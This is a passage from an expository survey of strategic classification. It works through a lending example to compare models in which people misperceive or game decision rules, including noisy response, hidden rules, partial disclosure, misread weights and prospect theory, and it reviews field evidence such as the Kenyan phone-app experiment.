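In the lending example, suppose scores are spread evenly and σ is 4. A cutoff is stable when the applicants who end up at it are equally likely to repay and default, which happens at about 62.5. A lender who starts at 60 and retrains moves to about 61.5, then 62.1, and settles near 62.5. If a tenth of applicants never respond, a stable cutoff still exists, at about 61.9. With exact best response instead, the cutoff would settle at 65 if everyone responded and would cycle if a tenth never did. In simulations by Jagadeesan and colleagues, noisy response likewise reduced the large swings in the cutoff and led to a lower stable point.

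They also limit how fast the data can change. For any two rules θ and θ′,

TV(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖ / 2σ,

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The proof treats each agent as a pair, made up of their original features and the rule they perceive. Changing the rule only shifts the normal distribution of perceived rules, and calculating everyone's response from these pairs can't make the two populations more different than the pairs were.

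If σ is 4, moving the cutoff by a hundredth of a point changes the probability of any event by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Under exact best response, the same change would move the entire spike, about a tenth of all applicants. The bound weakens as σ falls, and with very small errors the data can again change almost abruptly.

### The best cutoff and who pays for it

The best threshold under noisy response is also no higher than the one under exact best response, by the general result on thresholds. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the social burden is strictly lower under noisy response when the cost is proportional to distance and the best threshold for exact best response lies within the range of possible thresholds.

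They simulated 100,000 individuals, half with good outcomes and scores centred on 1, and half with bad outcomes and scores centred on 0. The optimal threshold and the social burden both fell as σ grew, and as the share of people who never respond grew. Over much of the range, both were well below their values under exact best response.

In the lending example, the best cutoff falls from 70 to 60. This table gives the averages for σ = 4, with one applicant at each whole score.

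| Cutoff | Bad loans | Qualified applicants without a loan | Social burden | Average spending by qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 65 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 70 | 0 | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A lender who planned for exact best response would choose a cutoff of 70 and turn away almost seven good borrowers to prevent about three bad loans. The best cutoff is 60 for any σ above zero, because an applicant who has to raise their score always has less than an even chance of getting a loan. Raising the cutoff by a point therefore keeps out more good borrowers than bad ones. The best cutoff drops all the way from 70 to 60 because everyone at 60 or above repays and nobody below does. In the simulation, where good and bad borrowers had overlapping scores, it fell more gradually.

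Retraining now errs in the opposite direction. Instead of stopping short of the optimum, it goes past 60 and stops at 62.5.

The last column of the table shows a weakness in using social burden to compare the models. The measure assumes that applicants climb exactly as far as they need to. At a cutoff of 60, the burden is zero for the 41 applicants who would repay, yet together they spend 0.47 on unnecessary climbs. At 65, they also spend more than the burden. At 70, they spend less, but only because some give up or stop short and so don't get the loan.

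The lower burden that Jagadeesan and colleagues prove therefore comes from the lower threshold, and does not show that people benefit from misperceiving the rule. The result still supports their advice to the lender, because with a threshold of 60 all qualified applicants get loans and spend less in total than they would at 70.

### Estimating the size of the error

An institution that wants to use the model needs to know σ as well as the cost function. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest asking a random sample of people how they perceive the rule. A lender could ask applicants what score they think they need and estimate σ from the spread of their answers. It could then calculate how applicants would respond to any cutoff without trying it on anyone.

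They also work out how much a wrong estimate could matter. If the institution estimates σ as s and chooses the best rule on that basis, its error rate exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

√( m · |σ² − s²| / min(σ², s²) ),

where m is the number of features. This guarantee is weak unless the estimate is very good. If the true σ is 4 and the lender estimates it as 5, the formula allows the error rate to be 75 percentage points too high. Even an estimate of 4.1 allows about 22 points. The actual loss may be far smaller. In the lending example it is zero, because the best cutoff is 60 whatever the lender thinks σ is.

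A survey measures only part of what η is meant to represent. It can show that applicants don't know the cutoff, but an applicant who states the cutoff correctly may still lack the control to reach it.

### Imperfect control as a rival explanation

Imperfect control can also explain smooth data and failed attempts, so a smooth distribution of scores does not prove that people misperceive the rule. Sahoo and Wager assume that an agent knows the previous threshold, picks a target, and ends up at that target plus normally distributed noise. If the noise is large enough relative to the curvature of the cost function, the chosen target changes smoothly with the threshold. If the noise is too small, the target can jump, and a stable threshold may not exist.

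The two explanations can make very different predictions about who moves. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, also study agents who know the rule but whose features come out with noise. They show that raising one's aim by a point can increase the chance of acceptance by no more than

1 / (σ√(2π)).

For σ = 4, this is 0.0997, which is less than the 0.1 that a point costs in the lending example, so no applicant would gain by moving. Under noisy response, by contrast, 79 per cent of applicants at 55 move. An applicant who knew that their idea of the cutoff might be four points off would face much the same calculation and would not move either.

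This kind of noise can help the institution by removing the incentive to game the classifier. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, it raises accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent, even though the institution sees less precise information.

With less noise, people with imperfect control do move, but they aim above the cutoff to leave a margin. If σ is 2, an applicant at 55 who maximises their expected payoff aims for about 62.4 and passes 88 per cent of the time. Under noisy response with the same σ, the applicant would have only a 49 per cent chance of passing, because agents who misperceive the rule leave no margin. If a lender could observe applicants before and after they moved, seeing most of them clear the cutoff would be some evidence of imperfect control, while seeing only about half clear it would be some evidence of misperception.

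The kind of noise also matters for learning algorithms, whose guarantees usually hold only when responses are exact. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) tested three algorithms on loan data after adding normally distributed noise to the responses they observed. As the noise grew, one became much worse at finding the best classifier, while the other two were less affected. The paper gives no theory for the noisy case and didn't test errors in the rule that agents perceive.

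### Telling perception from cost

If everyone knows the rule and best-responds to it, no valid cost function can reproduce noisy response, because anyone who moves would reach the cutoff, whatever their costs.

The argument assumes that acceptance by this lender is the only reward. If another lender has a cutoff of 57, moving from 55 to 57 is an exact best response to that lender's rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may use different cutoffs and may consider more than credit scores. A population facing several known cutoffs could look much like one that misperceives a single cutoff, so evidence of misperception is stronger where one institution makes the decision.

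Separating the effects of cost and perception also requires scores from before and after the response, because a rejected applicant at 57 may have climbed there from 55 or may have been there all along. Among applicants who move from 55, the noisy response model predicts final scores that follow a bell curve centred on 60, cut off at 55 and 65. The spread of the curve depends on σ, while the upper limit depends on the cost, which here keeps anyone from climbing more than ten points. If climbing cost half as much, the limit would rise to 75, but the centre and spread of the underlying curve would not change.

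This separation is less clear if costs vary, because there is no single upper limit. Applicants who don't move reveal even less about the cutoff they perceive. Half of those who stay at 55 think they already pass, and half think the cutoff is out of reach. Their scores are identical, but a survey could distinguish the two groups.

The usual way of estimating costs assumes that people perceive the rule correctly. The field experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* randomly assigned people each week to a control group or to a disclosed rule that paid them for changing one kind of phone use. The researchers assumed that the cost of a change rises with its square, so a person who knows the rule changes their behaviour by the payment per unit divided by a cost parameter. If everyone believed that the payment was half its true size, they would change half as much, and the estimated cost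 parameter would be twice the true one.

Errors that average out to zero would do less harm there, because the payment rose steadily with the behaviour. Some people would change too much and others too little, but the average change would still be right. At a cutoff, the errors don't cancel. Applicants at 55 climb 3.9 points on average when σ is 4, compared with five under exact best response, because those who badly misjudge the cutoff in either direction don't move at all. A lender who assumed that applicants knew the rule would infer the wrong costs from this average.

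Other departures from exact best response make the problem harder. *Beyond Rational Illusion* draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people weigh costs differently from benefits. Someone who counts every cost double acts like someone whose costs are double, so data on responses alone can't distinguish the two.

An experiment can help by changing what people believe about the rule while leaving their costs alone. Sahoo and Wager propose such an experiment, though their aim is to estimate how a small change in a policy would affect its value. The institution tells each agent that it will use a slightly different selection rule and threshold for them, and then scores them accordingly. In the noisy response model, this assigns part of η at random. If people believe what they are told, differences in their responses show how behaviour depends on the perceived rule.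 A separate experiment that subsidised the cost of moving would show how behaviour depends on cost.

Even good data would be of little use for testing a response model that could fit anything. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a population with unrestricted response types can reproduce any distribution map, as long as the original distribution has no point masses and responding doesn't change the share of people with good outcomes. Their construction needs only two types of agent, one for people with good outcomes and one for people with bad outcomes. Each group shifts its features to match the distribution the map requires.

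Noisy response is testable because it rules out most such populations. It assumes that everyone has the same σ and that the errors average zero and are independent of whether a person would repay. For σ = 4 and a cutoff of 60, it predicts that movers who start at 55 pass and fall short equally often, and that among movers who start at 52, about five fall short for every two who pass.

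## Hidden rules and misread rules: other models of perception

The noisy response model treats an agent's error about the rule as random and zero on average, whatever its source. Other perceptual models specify where the error comes from. In some, the institution hides its rule, and people infer it from past decisions, hints or earlier rules. In others, the institution publishes the rule and people misread it. These errors need not average to zero, and they may depend on whom a person knows or which features they are strong in.

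### Learning a hidden rule from past decisions

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that keeps its rule secret. Applicants see a sample of m past cases, each with its features and the lender's decision. They train a classifier f̂ on this sample and best-respond to f̂ instead of the true rule f. The sample might come from friends, or from a public campaign like the German one that collected people's data to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score.

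The lender chooses f as if applicants knew it. Ghalme and colleagues call such a firm optimistic, because it assumes that a rule designed for well-informed applicants will also work on half-informed ones. They define the price of opacity as the difference in error rate between hiding a rule and publishing it:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

Here err(f, f̂) is the share of people whom f misclassifies after they have responded to f̂. If the price is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing the same rule.

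In the lending example, a lender that publishes a cutoff of 70 makes no errors. Suppose it hides the cutoff, and applicants infer that it is 69. The true and inferred rules disagree about only one score out of 101. But the applicants from 59 to 68 raise their scores to 69, the applicant already at 69 stays there, and the lender rejects them all. Ten of these eleven are good borrowers, so the price of opacity is 10/101, or about 10 percentage points.

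Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose decision changes, because this set can be much larger than the set of people about whom the two rules disagree. They prove that everyone in this set would get a positive decision if the rule were published and gets a negative one when it is hidden. An inferred cutoff of 71 would do much less damage than one of 69. The applicants from 61 to 69 would climb to 71 and get their loans, and only the applicant at 60, who would now think a loan was out of reach, would miss out.

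The effect on the lender's error rate depends on who is in the enlargement set. Turning away a good borrower adds an error. Turning away a bad one removes an error that the lender would have made with a published rule, so the number of errors removed cannot exceed the number it would have made. If P(E) is the share of people in the set, the price of opacity is therefore at least P(E) − 2 err(f, f), and it must be positive whenever

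P(E) > 2 err(f, f).

Ghalme and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient. They split err(f, f) into the lowest error any rule could achieve and the extra error the lender makes because it learned its rule from limited data.

The price of opacity can also be negative. If the lender had left its cutoff at 60 and applicants inferred 59, the ten bad borrowers who would have raised their scores to 60 would stop at 59 or below, and hiding the rule would prevent all ten bad loans. In this example, secrecy helps a lender that hasn't adjusted its cutoff for applicants' responses and hurts one that has.

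The definition compares hiding and publishing the same rule, but a lender that hides its rule might choose a different one. If it knew that applicants always guessed one point too low, it could hide a cutoff of 60 and make no mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues also analyse a lender that can anticipate f̂ and show that a generalised form of the standard theory applies to it. They consider this case less realistic because hiding a rule from applicants usually also prevents the firm from knowing how they will respond.

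They tested the theory in two simulations. In the first, scores have a standard normal distribution, people above 0 are qualified, and anyone can raise their score by up to two units, so the best published cutoff is 2. Each person estimates the cutoff from their own sample. With very small samples, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points. It fell to about 30 points with samples of around 100 and then levelled off, even though people's estimates were by then almost exact. Most qualified people start between 0 and 2 and have to climb to the cutoff, so an estimate that is even slightly too low leads to rejection, as a slight shortfall also does under noisy response.

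The second simulation used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The site's risk scores served as the outcome, and the rule used six features that borrowers can change, such as the amount requested and how much of their card limit they use. The price of opacity fell from about 9 percentage points with small samples to about 4 points with samples of 4,096. With small samples, roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers who would have got loans under a published rule did not get them under the hidden one.

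These results depend on how the simulated borrowers behave. Each one fits a classifier to a handful of cases and then moves exactly to that classifier's boundary. Real borrowers who knew they had seen only a few cases might move past the boundary to be safe, which would probably reduce the price of opacity.

Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's social network to follow individual borrowers, assuming that each learned from people up to two links away. One borrower qualified for a loan as she was, but lenders had turned down all but one of her contacts. She wrongly concluded that she had to change her features, and she lost the loan because of the change. This can happen when there are several features, because someone who misjudges the rule can move in the wrong direction, but not when there is a single score that applicants only ever raise.

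### Releasing part of the truth

An institution can also reveal something about its rule without publishing all of it. An employer may tell candidates that the interview will cover certain topics, and a lender may list the features it ignores. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, model announcements like these. All agents start with the same prior, which assigns a probability to each rule the institution might be using. The institution announces a set of rules H that must include the true one. Agents rule out everything outside H, rescale the remaining probabilities, and choose the x′ that maximises

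Pr(acceptance at x′, given H) − c(x, x′).

These agents know that they are uncertain about the rule, so, unlike agents in the noisy response model, they may aim higher to be safe or decide that the chance of success is not worth the cost.

Suppose the lender has fixed its cutoff at 65, and applicants initially think every cutoff from 50 to 90 is equally likely. As before, only those who start at 60 or above would repay.

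| Lender's announcement | Response | Bad loans | Good borrowers without a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody climbs | 0 | 5 |
| "The cutoff is 65" | Applicants from 55 to 64 climb to 65 | 5 | 0 |
| "The cutoff is between 62 and 70" | Applicants from 60 to 69 climb to 70 | 0 | 0 |

If the lender announces nothing, each extra point raises an applicant's perceived chance of a loan by 1/40, which is worth 0.025 and costs 0.1, so nobody climbs. If it announces a range of eight points, each point within the range adds 1/8 to the perceived chance, which is worth 0.125. That exceeds the cost, so anyone who climbs goes all the way to 70. The climb is worth the cost only for applicants who start at 60 or above, and they are the ones who would repay.

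Cohen and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for uniform priors in general: nobody moves if the announced range is wide, but if it is narrow, everyone who finds it worthwhile moves to the top of the range. An institution that chooses a narrow range therefore wants the top to be as close as possible to the highest score worth reaching for someone who just meets the true standard.

In the example, the good borrowers who start between 60 and 69 pay for the lender's accuracy. They spend a total of 5.5, the same as they would if the lender published a cutoff of 70. Publishing 70 would also eliminate the lender's errors, so the vague announcement is useful only because the lender cannot change its cutoff.

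An example in Cohen and colleagues has a similar limit. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, agents are qualified from 1.9 upwards, and they are willing to climb at most one unit to be accepted. An institution that published its rule would ideally set the cutoff at 2.9, but scores stop at 2. With a published cutoff of 2, everyone above 1 gets in, and accuracy is 55 per cent. If the institution keeps the cutoff at 2 but doesn't publish it, agents in the example think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is 1.8 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 2. Moving up to 2 for the extra 10 per cent chance is then worthwhile only for those already above 1.9. Everyone else stops short of 2, and accuracy rises to 100 per cent.

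The institution says nothing false in either example, but it benefits from people's false beliefs. In the second example, people are 90 per cent sure of a cutoff that it is not using. The model assumes that agents never ask why the institution chose its announcement. After enough decisions, applicants could work out that people at 65 were getting loans, and the vague range would stop working.

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, include this kind of learning in a model of fairness constraints, such as a requirement to accept two groups at equal rates. They argue that publishing the constraint can let advantaged people exploit it, while hiding it leads the institution to reject more qualified people. In their model, the institution publishes a list of possible constraints without saying which one it uses, and agents update their beliefs after each decision. They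 prove that these beliefs converge to the true constraint.

The best announcement also depends on which mistakes matter most. Cohen and colleagues show that, for any prior over a finite list of cutoffs, full disclosure minimises wrongful rejections if the cutoff is at or above the true standard. If an institution cares only about wrongful acceptances, saying nothing is at least as good as full disclosure. Finding the most accurate announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary priors, but they give an efficient algorithm for when agents consider every cutoff on a finite list equally likely.

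### Unequal and outdated information

People who learn about a rule from those around them may learn different things. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) model two groups that infer a hidden scoring rule from their own members' past scores. If nobody in a group has ever had a mortgage, for example, its members' scores reveal nothing about the weight on mortgages, and the group acts as if that weight were zero. In general, a group perceives the true weights projected onto the space that its members' features span. They prove that even a rule chosen to maximise the total improvement of both groups can make one group's true quality worse, although the institution in this model knows exactly how features relate to true quality. Both groups are sure to improve under certain conditions, for instance if they face similar costs.

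Differences in cost can also create a payoff gap between groups when everyone's information is equally noisy. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) compares naive agents, who take a noisy signal of the rule at face value, with Bayesian agents, who combine it with prior beliefs. For naive agents, the payoff gap between a low-cost and a high-cost group can grow without limit as the noise increases, and the low-cost group can suffer more.

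A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature has a true weight of 1, changing it by Δ costs kΔ²/2, and a naive agent perceives the weight as 1 + η. The agent changes the feature by (1 + η)/k and receives an average payoff of

(1 − σ²) / 2k.

Without noise, agents with k = 1 gain 0.5 and those with k = 2 gain 0.25. If σ is 2, they lose 1.5 and 0.75 respectively. The agents with k = 1 lose more because they can change more easily, so they respond more strongly to false signals. Bayesian agents give a noisy signal less weight, and Avasarala and colleagues show that the gap between groups then stays bounded.

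Agents may also have outdated information, as when applicants know only a university's cutoffs from previous years. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, agents arrive one at a time, and the institution revises its rule as it learns from its mistakes. Agents who don't know the current rule respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts δ times as much as the next one, with δ between 0 and 1. When agents know the current rule, the worst-case number of mistakes is proportional to k_out · d, where k_out is the largest number of feature sets that any agent can reach and d measures the complexity of the class of possible rules. When they respond to past rules, the paper's algorithm may make up to about k_in / (1 − δ) times as many mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here k_in is the largest number of starting points from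 which agents can reach the same features.

The factor 1/(1 − δ) reflects how long agents remember old rules. If δ is 0.9, an institution that has just found a perfect rule may keep making mistakes for around ten rounds, because people are still responding to its earlier rules. The factor k_in arises because people with no chance under the current rule may move anyway, which hides where they started. The paper proves that each factor is unavoidable in some cases for any algorithm that doesn't randomise. These worst-case results assume a sequence of agents chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible. They show that hiding the current rule can backfire, but not how often it does.

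### Misreading the weights of a published rule

People can misunderstand a rule even when it is published. They may misjudge how much each feature counts, or be unsure how changing one feature affects the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues model the first problem. In their model, the institution accepts anyone whose weighted score θ · x reaches a threshold, and the weights θ add up to 1. Agents know the threshold, but they perceive the weights as w instead of θ.

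One way to describe the distortion is the Prelec function, which economists use to describe how people misjudge probabilities:

q(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^a).

If a is 1, people perceive the weights correctly, and the distortion grows as a falls. The first feature's perceived weight is q(θ₁). Each later feature's perceived weight is the increase in q when its true weight is added to the sum of the true weights before it. With a = 0.5, q(0.7) is about 0.55, so people perceive weights of 0.7 and 0.3 as about 0.55 and 0.45.

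Oddly, the order of the weights matters in this formula. If the smaller weight comes first, people perceive the weights as 0.33 and 0.67, which is much closer to the true values. Ebrahimi and colleagues present the Prelec function as only one possible choice, and most of their results do not depend on it.

Suppose the threshold is 60 and an agent has features (40, 70). If cost increases with straight-line distance, the cheapest way to reach a perceived threshold is to move by

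(gap / ‖w‖²) · w,

where the gap is the threshold minus the agent's perceived score.

1. The agent's true score is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 70 = 49.
2. The perceived score is 0.55 × 40 + 0.45 × 70 = 53.5, so the perceived gap is 6.5.
3. The squared norm of the perceived weights is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so the agent moves by about (7.1, 5.8).
4. At the new features, (47.1, 75.8), the agent perceives a score of 60, but the true score is 55.7, and the institution rejects them.

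An agent who read the weights correctly would move by about (13.3, 5.7) and reach exactly 60. The misreading barely changes the agent's effort on the second feature but roughly halves its effort on the first.

The step in the paper's Lemma 1 is shorter than the one used here, apparently because it omits a division by the norm of the weights. With the step as written, even an agent who read the weights correctly would stop at 57.4. Lemma 2, which allows a different cost for each feature, gives the step used here when the costs are equal.

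The correction also limits one of the paper's conclusions. Ebrahimi and colleagues state that when agents think the threshold is closer than it is, they put too little effort into any feature whose weight they underestimate. With the corrected step, this is true when there are two features but can fail when there are three or more, because the direction of an agent's move depends on all the perceived weights.

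Misreading can do more damage if each feature has a fixed cost per point. Agents then put all their effort into the feature with the lowest cost relative to its weight. Suppose a point costs 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The agent in the example would improve only the second feature and end up with a true score of 53.3, whereas someone who read the weights correctly would improve only the first.

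### Six ways to respond differently

With these weights, an agent's perceived score exceeds their true score by 0.15 × (second feature − first feature). People stronger in the second feature overestimate their score, and people stronger in the first underestimate it. Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the agents whose behaviour changes into six regions. The table gives one agent from each, assuming that cost again depends on straight-line distance and that nobody moves more than 15 points.

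| Features | True score | Perceived score | Response | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (45, 80) | 55.5 | 60.8 | Stays, believing they already pass | Rejected |
| (30, 80) | 45.0 | 52.5 | Moves, though the threshold is out of reach | Rejected |
| (40, 70) | 49.0 | 53.5 | Moves, but not far enough | Rejected |
| (60, 50) | 57.0 | 55.5 | Moves further than necessary | Accepted |
| (70, 40) | 61.0 | 56.5 | Moves, though they already pass | Accepted |
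| (65, 20) | 51.5 | 44.8 | Stays, believing the threshold is out of reach | Rejected |

The agents at (45, 80), (40, 70) and (65, 20) would all have succeeded if they had read the weights correctly.

Similar mistakes occur at random under noisy response, but here everyone with the same features makes the same mistake, so the errors don't cancel out across a large population. If one group tends to be stronger in the feature that people overrate, its members are more likely to fall short. Ebrahimi and colleagues found some support for systematic misreading in a study of 100 people, many of whom put too little effort into the most important feature.

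### When misreading hurts the institution

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that when people game a rule badly because they misread it, the institution that set the rule can end up better or worse off. Suppose the institution designed its rule for people who read it correctly, gains a fixed amount from each qualified person it accepts, and loses a fixed amount on each unqualified one. The effect then depends on the people who would have reached the threshold with a correct reading but miss it because of their bias. The bias helps the institution if the losses avoided on the unqualified members of this group exceed the gains missed on the qualified ones, and hurts it otherwise. The paper's Proposition 2 appears to state these two conditions the wrong way round, though the explanation that follows it matches the account here.

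The same comparison determines whether the price of opacity is positive, so hiding the rule hurts the lender at a cutoff of 70 and helps it at 60.

In one simulation with two features by Ebrahimi and colleagues, an institution that knew about the bias and chose the best rule for biased agents still did worse than it would have done with unbiased ones. The qualified agents, however, were better off overall than without the bias, because the institution had changed its rule. If the rule stays the same, misreading it can only reduce agents' total payoff.

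### Loss aversion, reference points and distorted probabilities

People may also weigh costs and rewards in unusual ways. *Beyond Rational Illusion* combines three biases from prospect theory. Loss aversion means that losses count for more than equal gains. Reference dependence means that people judge an outcome against what they expected. Probability distortion means that they overweight small chances and underweight large ones. An agent chooses the x′ that maximises

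W(p)(1 − ρ)^α − κ W(1 − p) ρ^β − κλ c(x, x′)^β.

The probability p is the agent's estimate of their chance of acceptance at x′, which they base on past outcomes because they cannot see the current rule. The function W distorts this probability. With the paper's default setting, a 5 per cent chance counts as about 11 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance as about 68 per cent. The reference point ρ is a rough, rounded sense of the agent's initial chance of success. The parameter κ (default 2.25) measures loss aversion, λ scales the cost, and α and β (defaults 0.8 and 0.7) make each additional unit of gain or loss matter less.

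The formula can be applied to an applicant who knows the lender's cutoff, so that p is either 0 or 1, with λ set to 1. Climbing is worthwhile if

κ c^β ≤ (1 − ρ)^α + κ ρ^β.

An applicant who had expected no chance of a loan (ρ = 0) would climb at most 3.1 points. The limit is 6.0 points for ρ = 0.2 and 9.7 for ρ = 0.8, compared with 10 under exact best response. People who think they are likely to succeed try harder, because they would experience rejection as a loss.

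This model has both perceptual and cost-based elements. The estimate p and the distortion W describe how agents perceive the rule. Loss aversion multiplies the perceived cost of changing features by κ, and the reference point alters the perceived reward. A lender that explained its rule more clearly might correct applicants' estimates of their chances, but they would dislike the cost just as much. *Beyond Rational Illusion* treats multiplying the cost by κ as a modelling choice, and also allows a version in which effort is an ordinary cost that κ does not multiply.

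The paper describes two ways a classifier trained on exact best responses can fail. One is over-defence, which means guarding against changes that people do not make. If the lender sets a cutoff of 70 and all applicants have ρ = 0, only those from 67 to 69 climb, and the seven good borrowers from 60 to 66 go without loans.

Under-defence means people change their features more than the institution expected. *Beyond Rational Illusion* illustrates it with agents who overshoot the boundary of a linear classifier, but overshooting cannot cause an error by itself. The lender treats an applicant who climbs to 75 the same as one who stops at 70. Under-defence is a problem only if people move when they would otherwise have stayed put. In the version where effort is an ordinary cost, an applicant with ρ = 0.8 would spend up to about three times the value of the loan to avoid rejection. A cutoff of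 70 would then no longer keep out every bad borrower, because that guarantee assumes nobody spends more than the loan is worth.

The paper tested its approach on six datasets for tasks such as predicting credit card defaults and detecting spam. It compared a standard classifier, trained on exact best responses, with one trained on responses from the prospect-theory model.

| Simulated agents | Change in accuracy from using the prospect-theory model |
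|---|---|
| All biased | 9 to 13 percentage points higher |
| One-fifth exact, the rest biased | 4 to 9 points higher |
| All exact | From 3 points lower to 1 point higher |

On the credit card data, for example, accuracy against biased agents was 82.4 per cent with the prospect-theory model and 69.5 per cent without it. In a separate test on a mixed population, leaving out any one of the three biases reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, so no single bias accounts for most of the gain.

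The simulated biased agents followed the same formula that was built into the classifier, with similar parameters. In one run, their values of κ were 1.8, 2 and 2.25, while the classifier used 2.25. These gains therefore show how much an institution could benefit from having roughly the right model, but they provide little evidence about whether real people behave this way.

A more informative test in *Beyond Rational Illusion* compared predictions with human choices, using two datasets that Ebrahimi and colleagues had released, one on hiring and one on medical treatment. The prospect-theory model raised accuracy from 68.4 to 79.8 per cent on the hiring data and from 71.9 to 78.3 per cent on the medical data. It also cut the average distance between predicted and actual changes by half on the hiring data and about a third on the medical data.

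This is evidence that those participants did not follow exact best response, but it is weaker evidence for prospect theory. The comparison included only one other model, exact best response, which has no psychological parameters to adjust. A model in which people misread the classifier's weights, or simply face higher costs, might have fitted the same choices equally well.

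## What field data and experiments show about responses

Most of the responses described so far came from simulated agents. Data on real people can help choose between the models. In population data, researchers can look for the spike and the empty band that exact best response produces at a cutoff. In data that track individuals, they can check which features people change. Exact best response predicts that people who know a rule will change the features it rewards. A perceptual model predicts that people will act on their beliefs about the rule, even when those beliefs lead them to change features in the wrong direction.

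### Scores around a cutoff

FICO scores, which rate credit in the US, run from 300 to 850. In 2003, lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a loan at the best rates. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that scores in a data set from that year appear to be distributed continuously, with no jump at 620. They conclude that the scores cannot come from people responding exactly to a single threshold.

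That conclusion is narrow, because lenders may have used different cutoffs. Suppose the lending example has eleven lenders, with cutoffs at every whole score from 55 to 65, and each lender has one applicant at every score. All applicants know their own lender's cutoff and respond exactly. Each lender then sees eleven applicants at its cutoff and none in the ten points below. But the combined records show 15 applicants at 59, 16 at 60 and 17 at 61, with no sharp jump around 60. Sharp steps remain only at the ends of the range, such as the rise from one applicant at 54 to eleven at 55. Those steps would be smaller if few lenders used the most extreme cutoffs.

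Restaurant ratings don't have this problem, because Yelp applies the same thresholds to every restaurant. The site rounds average ratings to the nearest half star, so an average of 3.74 appears as 3.5 stars and 3.75 appears as 4. The displayed rating affects how many customers come, and a restaurant can raise its rating by posting fake reviews. Anderson and Magruder (2012), whose work Jagadeesan and colleagues cite, found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding thresholds.

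A restaurant can't choose its average exactly, so a spike above the threshold would be blurred even if every owner knew the rule. With 20 reviews averaging 3.70, one fake five-star review raises the average to 3.76. But if most owners just below the threshold were willing to post a fake review or two, there should still be a gap there. The smooth distribution suggests that many owners do not respond. They may be honest, afraid of getting caught or unaware of how close they are to the next half star. Honesty and fear would count as high costs and unawareness as misperception, and the distribution of ratings doesn't show which is responsible.

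The clearest spikes come from high school exit exams in New York. Dee and colleagues (2019) found that the distribution of scores spiked at the cutoffs because teachers who graded the exams raised some scores to just above them. The spikes disappeared after reforms in 2012 largely took away teachers' ability to do this.

Jagadeesan and colleagues infer that students do not best respond exactly. The evidence supports this, but it does not show that students misperceive the cutoff. A student may know the pass mark and still be unable to choose a score one point above it, whereas a teacher could add exactly the missing points. The reforms changed who could control the score but left the cutoff the same. The New York data are therefore better evidence for imperfect control, as in Sahoo and Wager's model, than for misperception.

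Evidence from welfare programmes shows that people respond to rules, but reveals less about how accurately they perceive them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites Camacho and Conover's (2011) study of Colombia, where manipulation reached an amount equal to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned the eligibility rule for social programmes. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of people hiding assets and of families borrowing and lending children. Either a cost-based or a perceptual model could account for manipulation on this scale.

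People may also respond before anyone tells them a rule. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to an Indonesian census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey. Respondents seem to have guessed that a television would make them look too wealthy for benefits. A model of this behaviour has to include their guess as well as the cost of giving a false answer.

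### The Kenyan phone experiment

The field experiment in Kenya that provided the cost estimates described earlier followed the same people with and without a rule to respond to. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) gives revised results for the experiment's 1,557 participants, all smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi.

The researchers built an app that resembled those of digital lenders, which score borrowers on how they use their phones. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan at the time. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income or intelligence.

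Participants received 100 Kenyan shillings (about $1) a week for uploading their data, plus anything they earned under that week's rule. Some weeks were controls. In others, a simple rule paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, or a complex rule paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the participant as, say, a high earner. Average weekly payments were similar to the size of a typical digital loan, about $4.80.

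For the complex rules, the researchers randomly chose what the app would predict, whether it used a standard or a manipulation-robust rule, and whether participants could see the rule. When the rule was hidden, participants knew only what the app would predict and how much they could earn. When it was disclosed, they also saw the formula in words and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn for different amounts of each behaviour.

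The researchers tried to make the disclosed rules easy to understand, and used at most three features in each. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that people in focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the app offered "3 Ksh per 10 text messages" instead of 0.3 shillings per message. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, participants also discussed ways of changing their phone use when they enrolled. These conditions favour the cost-based model, since people had help reading the rule and finding easy ways to respond.

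However, the experiment cannot test for spikes because it had no cutoff at which a small change earned the whole reward. Payments rose steadily with the app's prediction, from a minimum of 50 shillings to a maximum of 1,000.

### Responses to payments for one behaviour

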